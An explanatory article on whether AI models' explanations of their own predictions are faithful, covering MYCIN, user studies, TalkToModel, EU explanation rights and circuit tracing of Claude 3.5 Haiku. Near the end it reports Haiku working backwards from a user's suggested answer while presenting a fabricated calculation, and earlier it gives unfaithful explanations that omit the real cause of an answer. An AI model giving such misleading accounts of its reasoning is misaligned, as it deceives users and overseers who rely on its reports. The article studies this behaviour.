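# AI systems that explain their own predictions: why people want them, and whether stated reasoning is accurate and true

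## What it means for an AI system to explain itself

An AI system explains itself when it makes a prediction and gives an account of why it made it. Researchers call the account a self-explanation if it is in ordinary language and comes from the same model that made the prediction. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write self-explanations on request and on almost any subject. Most other ways of explaining a model's prediction produce something very different from the answer a person would give.

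### One patient, three explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned records from a public heart-disease dataset into short descriptions and had language models decide whether each patient had the disease. One description is of a man between 40 and 50 with "nonanginal" chest pain, meaning pain that does not fit the usual pattern of pain from the heart. His blood pressure, cholesterol, fasting blood sugar and resting ECG are normal, and exercise brings on no angina. One stretch of his heart trace, the ST segment, is flat. Suppose a model puts the probability of heart disease at 62% and answers yes, and a doctor asks why. (The patient description is real research material. The 62% and the three answers that follow are inventions, for illustration only.)

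A data scientist might reply with a table:

| Input | Contribution to the predicted probability |
|---|---|
| Flat ST segment | +0.19 |
| Age between 40 and 50 | +0.16 |
| Male | +0.06 |
| Nonanginal chest pain | −0.08 |
| No angina during exercise | −0.07 |
| All the normal readings together | −0.04 |

This is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, work without looking inside the model. They alter parts of the input, run the model again and record how the prediction changes (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, 2025). From many such runs they build a much simpler model that imitates the original for inputs similar to this patient's, and the table lists the simpler model's weights. In SHAP the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and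 the model's average one (here 0.22, if the average is 40%). Because each input gets a separate score, the table cannot show how inputs interact, for example if age matters to the model only when the ST segment is flat.

A researcher with access to the network's internal units could instead give the doctor a map of them. It might show one group of units that responds to descriptions of middle-aged men, another that responds to abnormal heart traces, and the connections through which both raise the probability of "yes". This is neuron-level inspection, which explains a model by its internal units, the features they encode and the circuits they form. Few doctors could read such a map. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) say the method's main drawback as an explanation for users is that only people with advanced expertise can follow it.

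Or the doctor could ask the model, which might write: "The flat ST segment can be a sign that the heart is short of blood. Together with his chest pain, this makes heart disease likely." This is a self-explanation. It is short and easy to follow, and the doctor can ask follow-up questions.

The text also disagrees with the table. It gives the chest pain as a reason for the diagnosis, while in the table chest pain counts against it, and it leaves out age altogether. The table is itself an approximation, so the conflict alone doesn't show which account is wrong. But the table's numbers were measured by experiment on the model, while the text was written without any measurement. A table of scores would still be a self-explanation if the model wrote it on request, so the format doesn't show how an explanation was produced. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*,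 point out that language models can also list the words that supposedly mattered most to an answer, or describe a change of input that would have reversed it.

### How a language model writes an explanation

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. In the example, 62% would be the probability of "yes" at the point where the answer was due. The model produces its explanation in the same way, by predicting text. After the doctor types "why?", the model receives the patient description, its own answer and the question, and computes what text is likely to follow. Because the model learned from vast amounts of human writing,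 that text tends to resemble what a doctor would write.

Researchers dispute how much this rules out. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs, so genuine introspection is unlikely. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from the mechanism. A model's processing of the earlier text also feeds into each new token, so some trace of what drove the answer may be available when the explanation begins. The explanation doesn't have to use that trace, and it takes experiments to find out whether it does. Mayne and colleagues interpret their experiments as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack.

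The order of writing matters a good deal. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, sets out the sequence in symbols. With *x* for the prompt, *c* for the chain of thought and *a* for the answer:

*c* ~ P( · | *x* ), then *a* ~ P( · | *x*, *c* )

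The model draws the chain of thought given the prompt, and then draws the answer given the prompt and the chain of thought together. The steps are part of the input to the answer, and they can change it. In a post-hoc explanation, which the model writes after the answer, the order is reversed. With *e* for the explanation:

*a* ~ P( · | *x* ), then *e* ~ P( · | *x*, *a* )

A model writes a post-hoc explanation after its answer is fixed, so the explanation may describe the cause of the answer correctly, but it cannot have been part of that cause. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, have made it very common for the explanation to come first.

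Whether an explanation comes before or after the answer doesn't always show whether it affected the answer. A request for an explanation can change the answer even when the explanation comes last, because the request is in the prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which merely asking for explanations made predictions worse. A chain of thought can also come first without affecting the answer. Agarwal and colleagues describe a test for this, which Lanham and colleagues devised in 2023. The experimenter cuts the chain of thought off partway, makes the model answer at once, and compares that answer with the one it gives after the full text. If the answer is the same wherever the cut falls, it was probably determined before the reasoning began, which would make the reasoning a justification after the fact even though it appears first.

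### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually determined the model's answer, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a human reader. It can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse.

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be implausible. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, recounts the standard example, a mid-1990s project on pneumonia. The project aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the systems learned explicit rules from patient records, including the rule that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Any doctor would reject that rule, but the system had learned it from a real pattern in the records and would apply it. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia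 straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. An explanation that cited this rule would describe the model accurately but would be terrible medical advice. It would also be useful, because a doctor who can see the rule can remove it before an asthmatic is sent home because of it.

An explanation can sound reasonable but leave out something that affected the answer, and this is hard to notice. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which a language model has to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw-in" is plausible. When option A is "implausible" and option B is "plausible", the model chooses B and explains that throw-ins are common in football and a skilled player like Silva could well take one. When the labels are swapped, it chooses B again, which now means "implausible", and explains that goalkeepers or defenders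 usually take throws and midfielders don't. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that changed.

Most explanations are neither completely faithful nor completely unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues illustrate faithfulness with two heart patients who differ only in age. The model gives opposite answers for the two patients, so age is a determining factor, and a faithful explanation should mention its influence. If the invented model above behaved the same way, its two-sentence explanation would be unfaithful in leaving out age, though the flat ST segment might well have mattered too. For such reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is instead of classifying it as faithful or not.

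Plausibility also varies with the reader. A layperson may find "flat ST segment" impressive, but a cardiologist will notice that nonanginal pain is odd evidence for heart disease. Plausibility is easy to measure because researchers can ask people. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has the true explanation of a large network's output to compare with the stated one, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues base their method on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs.

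### From MYCIN to language models

Some early AI systems hardly raised the problem. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on diagnosing and treating bacterial infections. It reasoned with rules gathered from specialists, and each rule had a number for the strength of the evidence. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by the project's members, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule in use as programming code. The group then saw that a physician would find the same rule useful if it were in English. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added another, HOW.

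*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established (the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen) and then gives the rule: if the patient did *not* catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. A second WHY brings up the higher-level rule that uses the category, and HOW brings up the rule behind the finding about oxygen. When the doctor asks how the program knows that the organism is gram-negative, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

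Two design features made this possible. The builders composed all the rules from about 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English by filling in blanks. During the consultation, it also kept a "history tree", a record of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including which rules failed and at which clause. MYCIN's explanation was a printout of that record, so it was faithful by construction in the sense that the rule it showed was the rule it had used.

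MYCIN's explanations were incomplete, however. One of its rules held that if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) notes that MYCIN could print this rule but could not give the reason for it. William Clancey, a member of the project, attributed this to the form of the rules. He argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that they compress an underlying model of disease and can be justified only by appealing to that deeper knowledge. Other critics complained that a replay of the program's steps, though automatically faithful, often did not tell users what they wanted to know.

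A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, none of which is a rule that anyone could translate into English. On one of the pneumonia researchers' datasets, a neural network scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). Logistic regression, a simple formula with one visible weight per input, scored 0.77. The researchers still chose logistic regression for real patients. They reasoned that the network had surely picked up the asthma pattern too, which they could have repaired, but they worried about whatever else it had learned that nobody could see. Two decades later, Mueller and colleagues expected developers of explainable deep networks to struggle to match even the explanations that critics had found inadequate in the early 1980s.

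Language models again give fluent answers to "why?", and these read far better than MYCIN's. But MYCIN's answers were trustworthy because they came from its history tree, and a language model's text has no such tree behind it. Agarwal and colleagues add that the usual training favours plausibility, because models learn from human writing and then from people's ratings of their replies. A rater can reward an explanation for sounding right but cannot see whether it is true of the network.

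### Preference, accuracy and faithfulness

Much confusion about self-explanations comes from treating three questions as one: whether people want the explanation and like it when they get it, whether writing it makes the answer more accurate, and whether it truly describes how the model reached the answer. Evidence on one question is little help in answering the others. MYCIN's rule printouts were faithful but left users dissatisfied. The two accounts of the throw-in would satisfy many readers, but neither reports what influenced the answer. A chain of thought can help a model reach the right diagnosis and still omit the patient's age, even when age was the deciding factor. People who ask for explanations often want all of these qualities at once. The practitioners whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed named faithfulness and simplicity as their main requirements, though a reader can judge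 only simplicity from the explanation itself.

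## What doctors, policy researchers and the law ask for

*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with 26 people who regularly used explanation tools at work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and they used the tools to understand models that diagnose diseases ranging from diabetes to rare cancers. The other twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. Each interview lasted 30 minutes.

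All 26 had worked with feature-attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twelve had also used gradient-based methods, which score each input by how much the network's output responds to small changes in it. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood how any other method worked. When reading the output, everyone looked at the top five to eight features, 21 also checked whether certain features pushed the prediction up or down, and 19 compared features by sign, rank and size. With the invented heart-disease table, such a doctor would look first at the flat ST segment and the patient's age.

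### What the interviewees liked and missed

The interviewees found the existing tools useful. All 26 liked getting some understanding of deep-learning models, and 21 liked seeing which features counted for and against a prediction. But 25 disliked that they couldn't converse with an explanation, 24 that they couldn't follow up on it, and 23 that they couldn't ask their own questions. Twenty-four also disliked not knowing how accurate the explanation was, and one said, "I constantly struggle with worrying about using an incorrect explanation."

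The interviewers also asked what would make explanations better. Of the 26 people interviewed, 25 called full conversation with the model important. Twenty-four said the same of reliable measures of an explanation's accuracy and of better explanations for whole groups of cases, and 22 said so of the ability to ask custom questions. The questions alone don't explain the interest in conversation, since 24 people brought up dialogue before the interviewers did. But accuracy measures had almost as much support, so the interviews are equally good evidence that people want to know whether an explanation is right, which conversation alone does not tell them.

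Many interviewees compared the dialogue they had in mind to asking a colleague why she had made a particular diagnosis or risk assessment. Lakkaraju and colleagues sum this up as a wish to treat the model as "another colleague". The doctor would ask in ordinary words, the model would give some indication of how certain its answer was, and the next question could build on the last. The model would also be accountable, by which they mean that anyone could ask it to justify a decision. This is weaker than a human colleague's accountability, because a colleague who gives her reasons also commits herself to them, and others can hold her to them when a similar patient comes in.

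The interviews took place before ChatGPT existed. Lakkaraju and colleagues went on to sketch a system in which separate components interpret the question, run an explanation algorithm, write up the result and display it, rather than a chatbot that explains itself. They warned that free text from language models was unpredictable and could be wrong, and suggested that scripted replies might be necessary where errors were unacceptable.

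### TalkToModel

Several of the same researchers then built a system of this kind. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe a program that answers questions about any model that classifies rows of a table, such as patient records. It works in three steps:

1. **Parse the question.** A language model translates the user's sentence into a small programming language. The researchers trained it on 20,000 to 40,000 automatically generated pairs of sentences and commands for each dataset, and the software blocks any output that is not a valid command.
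2. **Run the commands.** The program filters the data, changes values, reruns the model under study or calls an explanation algorithm.
3. **Put the result in words.** The program fills in a template written for each type of command.

In one sample conversation, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. The program selects those patients, records the predictions, adds 10 to each BMI and runs the model again. It replies that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the group, and for 69.9% after the change. The user can then ask how important BMI is "for the over thirty group" without defining the group again, because the program can look up the last filter it applied.

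When a user asks why, TalkToModel falls back on feature attribution. Different algorithms can rank the features differently, so the program tries LIME at four settings, along with a version of SHAP, and tests the rankings against the model. The test disturbs some of a patient's values and measures how far the prediction moves:

Fudge(*f*, *x*, *m*) = (1/*N*) Σ | *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* + *ε*ₙ ⊙ *m*) |

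Here *f*(*x*) is the model's predicted probability for patient *x*. The list *m* has a 1 for each feature to disturb and a 0 for each feature to leave alone, and *ε*ₙ is a small random disturbance. The symbol ⊙ means that the program multiplies the two feature by feature, so only the chosen ones change. The sum runs over *N* = 10,000 random disturbances. (For categories such as sex, where small disturbances make no sense, the program sometimes swaps in another value from the dataset.) The program computes this score for an explanation's top feature, then for its top two, and so on up to half of all the features, and adds up the results:

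Faith = Σ Fudge(*f*, *x*, top *k* features), for *k* = 1 to *K*

The explanation with the highest total is selected. If a ranking has found the features the model relies on, changing those at the top should change the prediction a lot. This partly meets what 24 of the 26 interviewees wanted, but the selected explanation is only the best of a handful of candidates and could still be poor.

Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel on 45 healthcare workers, nearly all untrained in machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a popular dashboard that offers similar analyses through menus and charts.

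| | Healthcare workers | Machine-learning professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Found TalkToModel easier | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| Felt more confident with it | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| More likely to use it in future | 73.3% | 53.8% |
| Questions completed, dashboard | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Questions completed, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 93.9% |
| Correct among completed, dashboard | 66.1% | 62.5% |
| Correct among completed, TalkToModel | 91.8% | 100% |

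The paper's abstract highlights that 73% of healthcare workers would use TalkToModel over existing systems and that 85% of professionals found it easier. The first figure measures willingness to use the system, and the second measures ease of use. The 13 professionals made no mistakes with TalkToModel on the questions they completed, and most found it easier, but only seven said they would be more likely to use it. One wrote that they "would almost always rather look at the data" themselves.

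The accuracy figures measure whether people could find what the software had computed. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age to the model's prediction for one patient. The dashboard made such answers hard to find, and two questions that took several steps on it caused nearly half of the mistakes people made with it. TalkToModel cut the median time per question from 158.8 seconds to 76.3. The study is good evidence that conversation is a better way to get explanations than menus. It did not test whether the explanations were true of the model, or whether a doctor who read them would make better diagnoses.

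The parser also makes mistakes. On a test set of reworded questions, some of them complicated, its translation exactly matched the correct one 76.8% of the time for the diabetes data and 63.5% for a credit dataset. In the user study, where the questions were basic, it failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 inputs.

### Sentences, highlighted images and decision trees

TalkToModel and the dashboard differed in many ways besides the use of language. A driving experiment isolated the format of the explanation more cleanly. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city of seven by seven blocks with several roads closed. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and gave its reason as a sentence, an image with the important regions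 highlighted, or a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to the suggestion). About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations contained a giveaway, such as a reference to the weather, that the researchers had taught participants to look for.

Participants clearly preferred sentences and ranked decision trees last. They accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted images, and decision trees took them longest to read. But they made significantly fewer mistakes in a row with decision trees than with the other two formats. Silva and colleagues suggest that trees made it easier to see why the last decision had been wrong. The researchers also checked whether people did best with the format they liked best, and found no sign that they did.

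A follow-up with 60 people tested software that picks the explanation format for each person. One version used only the person's feedback, while another balanced that feedback against how well the person had done with each format. When the software followed only their preferences, people took longer routes and accepted more wrong advice, a problem that recurs in studies of AI advice.

The participants were mostly university students, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, putting a visible clue in every bad one. A real model's bad explanations may not contain such a clue, so the result supports sentences as a format for explanations but is little evidence of whether a model's own sentences deserve trust.

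### What the people who build these systems want

Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in explainable language processing between December 2023 and September 2024, most of them from industry. All 15 used LIME or SHAP, and 11 said their methods were not sufficient for their purposes. Seven worked on projects where explanation was a main requirement, typically in high-stakes fields such as finance and medicine. They usually aimed to justify a model's predictions to its users. One said that doctors and patients could be afraid to adopt a model that gave no reasons.

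These interviews qualify the 2022 findings. The industry experts wanted explanations tailored to each kind of user, better-maintained software and agreed tests of quality, but conversation is not among the seven remedies that Dhaini and colleagues drew from their answers. People who build systems may mind writing code less than doctors do. The experts also reported that their usual methods became infeasible on large language models because of the models' size and complexity. This is a practical reason, apart from preference, for interest in self-explanations, since asking the model to explain itself takes less computation.

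### Does a wish for dialogue mean a wish for self-explanations?

The doctors and policy researchers wanted to ask questions about a model in ordinary language, but they did not specify that the model itself should write the answers. These studies therefore don't show that people want models to explain themselves. In TalkToModel's user study, the diabetes model was a gradient-boosted tree, a large collection of small decision trees whose outputs the software adds together, and it cannot produce sentences. Separate algorithms generated every explanation by running experiments on it, and the language model only translated the questions.

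The 26 interviewees also listed their requirements for an explanation dialogue. The table below compares these requirements with a language model that explains itself. The right-hand column is an inference from how such models work, not something the interviewees said.

| Requirement | Interviewees who agreed | Does a self-explanation meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| No commands to learn or write | 24 | Yes |
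| The system describes the explanation's accuracy | 24 | Not reliably: the model can write an estimate, but nobody has measured it |
| Follow-up questions that keep the context | 23 | Yes |
| Replies in real time | 21 | Usually |
| The system decides which explanation to run | 17 | Yes, in that the user need not name a method |

Chatbots therefore keep the convenience of dialogue, since a doctor can question one without writing code and keep asking until she is satisfied. They provide accountability only in the thin sense that the model will always supply a justification when asked. She can hold the model to that justification only if it is faithful. TalkToModel's claim about raising BMI comes from an experiment that anyone with access can repeat, whereas a language model could write the same sentence without running one.

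None of these studies offered people a choice between self-explanations and neuron-level inspection, so we can only guess which they would prefer. Twelve of the interviewees had used gradient-based methods, which draw on a network's internals, but they saw only a score for each input. Presumably, doctors who don't want to write code wouldn't want to study a map of a network's units either, but they might not have to. TalkToModel lets users ask about SHAP scores in conversation, and a similar program could in principle do the same for findings about neurons. People's liking for words is a reason to deliver explanations in words, but it doesn't show which method should supply the content.

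### A refused phone contract

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. For years it was unclear how much this required. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment concerns a woman, CK, who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone operator that relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more than it already had.

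The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the score had come about. The company provided nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation. CK sued again, and a Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU.

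The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information did not match the facts. The score it had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. If the court was right, CK had received a simple explanation that did not reflect how she was actually assessed.

### Intelligible and true

The CJEU first considered the word "meaningful". Some language versions of the GDPR emphasise that the information must be useful or relevant, and others that it must be significant. The English and German words can mean both intelligible and of value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then considered the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their point of view, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

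The CJEU derived from this a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision and how.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended that the company disclose its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the GDPR,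 because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It added that the complexity of a company's system does not relieve the company of its duty to explain.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, a company might say that the applicant would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer. A layperson can understand that, and anyone with access to the scoring system can test it by changing that one value and running the system again.

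The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must describe the calculation really used, so a clear account of a different one is not enough. The CJEU said that if the real profiling had differed from the "equal weighting" calculation, CK was entitled to an explanation of the difference and of how the real result had come about. It left the Austrian courts to decide whether the company had misinformed her.

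Both demands matter for self-explanations. A map of a neural network's internal units would probably be unintelligible, as the formula was. A language model's account of its own decision would be easy to understand but might not describe the procedure actually applied. The duty also falls on the company, not its software, so a lender that copied a model's explanation into a refusal letter would presumably need an independent reason to believe it.

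The judgment gives people only limited means of checking what a company tells them. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be complete enough for CK to verify it herself, and the CJEU did not require this in its answer. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must show it to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

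The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies that only sell scores to decision-makers can also be covered, under a 2023 CJEU ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, calculating a score counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

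### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes the final decision with help from an AI system. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, except those under point 2. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III covers AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, among other fields, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

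A bank whose employee turns down a loan after reading a model's risk score might therefore owe the applicant an explanation under Article 86 even if the GDPR's right did not apply. The article requires an explanation of the decision and the AI system's part in it, which is less than a full account of how the model reached its output. It has no phrase as explicit as "actually applied", though it is hard to see how a false explanation could be meaningful. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If the bank bought its model, it may have little to base its explanation on besides the model's output and whatever the supplier has provided.

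It is not entirely clear when the right takes effect. *Article 113* of the original EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the law, including Article 86. Days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their dates, and the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes to the Act, none of them to Article 86. On that reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

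Article 86, however, applies only to "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2027 as the new application date for high-risk systems classified under Annex III. A company could argue that no system counts as high-risk for the purposes of Article 86 until then, so the right does not yet apply to anything. Article 86 appears to be formally in effect, but its practical force before December 2027 is uncertain until a court or regulator settles the point. The GDPR right that CK relied on does not depend on the outcome.

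## Inspecting neurons instead of asking the model

A company can explain the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data, as the CJEU requires, only if someone can find out what that procedure was. With a neural network, this means studying its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released the year before, arrived at its answers to a range of short prompts. They gave it the sum 36 + 59, for example, and also asked it how it had got the answer.

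### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found that Haiku instead runs two computations in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum. Internal units for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activate a unit for that pair, which activates another for "the sum is near 92". The other determines the last digit. Units for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a unit for that combination, which activates another for "the sum ends in 5".

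Neither computation is enough by itself, but 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't have to carry a digit, because the estimate takes in both numbers in full. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind these findings, also describes a path whose precision falls between the two.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same units involved. The explanation is right that the model looks up 6 + 9, but the trace contains no carried 1.

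Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until it predicted the right numbers, and nothing in that process made its method match the explanations. A reader would have no reason to doubt the model's explanation, since every step is correct arithmetic and the total is right.

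The unit for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in text that contains no sum. It was active when Haiku predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this unit with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that they understood what the unit does.

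### Why single neurons are hard to read

The units in this example are not neurons. A neuron in a language model takes in many numbers, combines them and passes on a single number, its activation. Most neurons in language models are *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things, so an active neuron could mean any of them. This makes it hard to read a network by finding out what makes each neuron active. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts.

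In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-4 first received passages of text marked with the neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. It then received only the description and predicted the neuron's activations on further passages. The description was scored by how closely these predictions tracked the real activations. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and a score of about 0 meant the description didn't help.

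Just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or higher, about one for every 300 neurons. The great majority scored poorly. A low score could mean that GPT-4 described the neuron badly, but a polysemantic neuron may have no good short description.

Researchers have since largely moved from neurons to *features*. They train a second network to re-express the neurons' activity using a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Features often correspond to something a person can name. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, researchers have used one such technique, the sparse autoencoder, on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Ameisen and colleagues found that features did substantially better than raw neurons in automated tests of interpretability. Some features are still polysemantic. For example, one that they grouped with the features for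 Michael Jordan responded more strongly to the word "synergy".

### How the researchers traced the circuit

Claude, like other current language models, alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and layers of neurons process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues trained a network called a *cross-layer transcoder* to stand in for the layers of neurons. Training minimised the sum of two penalties:

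Loss = Σ ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + *λ* Σ tanh( *c* · ‖*W*‖ · *a* )

Here *y* is the real output of a layer of neurons and *ŷ* is the transcoder's reconstruction, so the first term penalises errors. In the second term, *a* is a feature's activation, *W* stands for its outgoing weights, and *λ* and *c* are settings the researchers choose. This term penalises active features, which pushes the transcoder to use few of them. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token, and its reconstruction error was about 22%.

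To trace an answer, the researchers then went through five steps:

1. **Substitute.** They ran the model on the prompt and replaced its neurons with features. They added "error nodes" to make up for whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and kept the attention patterns fixed as they had been in the original run.
2. **Measure the connections.** With attention fixed, the effects of features on one another simply add up. The influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ, the activation of *s* times the weight of the connection.
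3. **Prune.** They removed features that contributed little to the answer. This typically cut their number by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
4. **Label.** They read passages that activate each remaining feature, gave the feature a name and grouped similar features together.
5. **Intervene.** They changed the groups' activations in the original model to see whether the answer changed as the diagram predicted.

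The last step matters most because the first four describe a substitute for the model. When the researchers reversed the activation of the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98. Its estimate of the sum's size held, but the last digit changed to 8, as it would for 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" produced 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The experiments support the two-path account but don't confirm every detail.

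Such a diagram leaves out a lot. Because the method takes attention patterns as given, it can show what information reached a position but not why the model moved it there. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the simplified diagrams depend on the researchers' judgement about what to group and omit.

The substitute may also reach the right output by a different route from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small artificial model whose workings were known in advance. The transcoder turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps, which the penalty on active features encouraged. Evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary. But the result means that inspection can be unfaithful too, and that a traced circuit is credible mainly where someone has tested it by intervening.

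### The case for inspection

Supporters of inspection value it because it doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. Anthropic presents it as a way to check whether a model is "worthy of our trust". The model's false account of how it did addition was harmless, but researchers have used the same method to find more troubling false accounts.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5. Haiku apparently could not work out the cosine. In the prompt, the user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. Changing the user's suggested answer also changed the written calculation to match.

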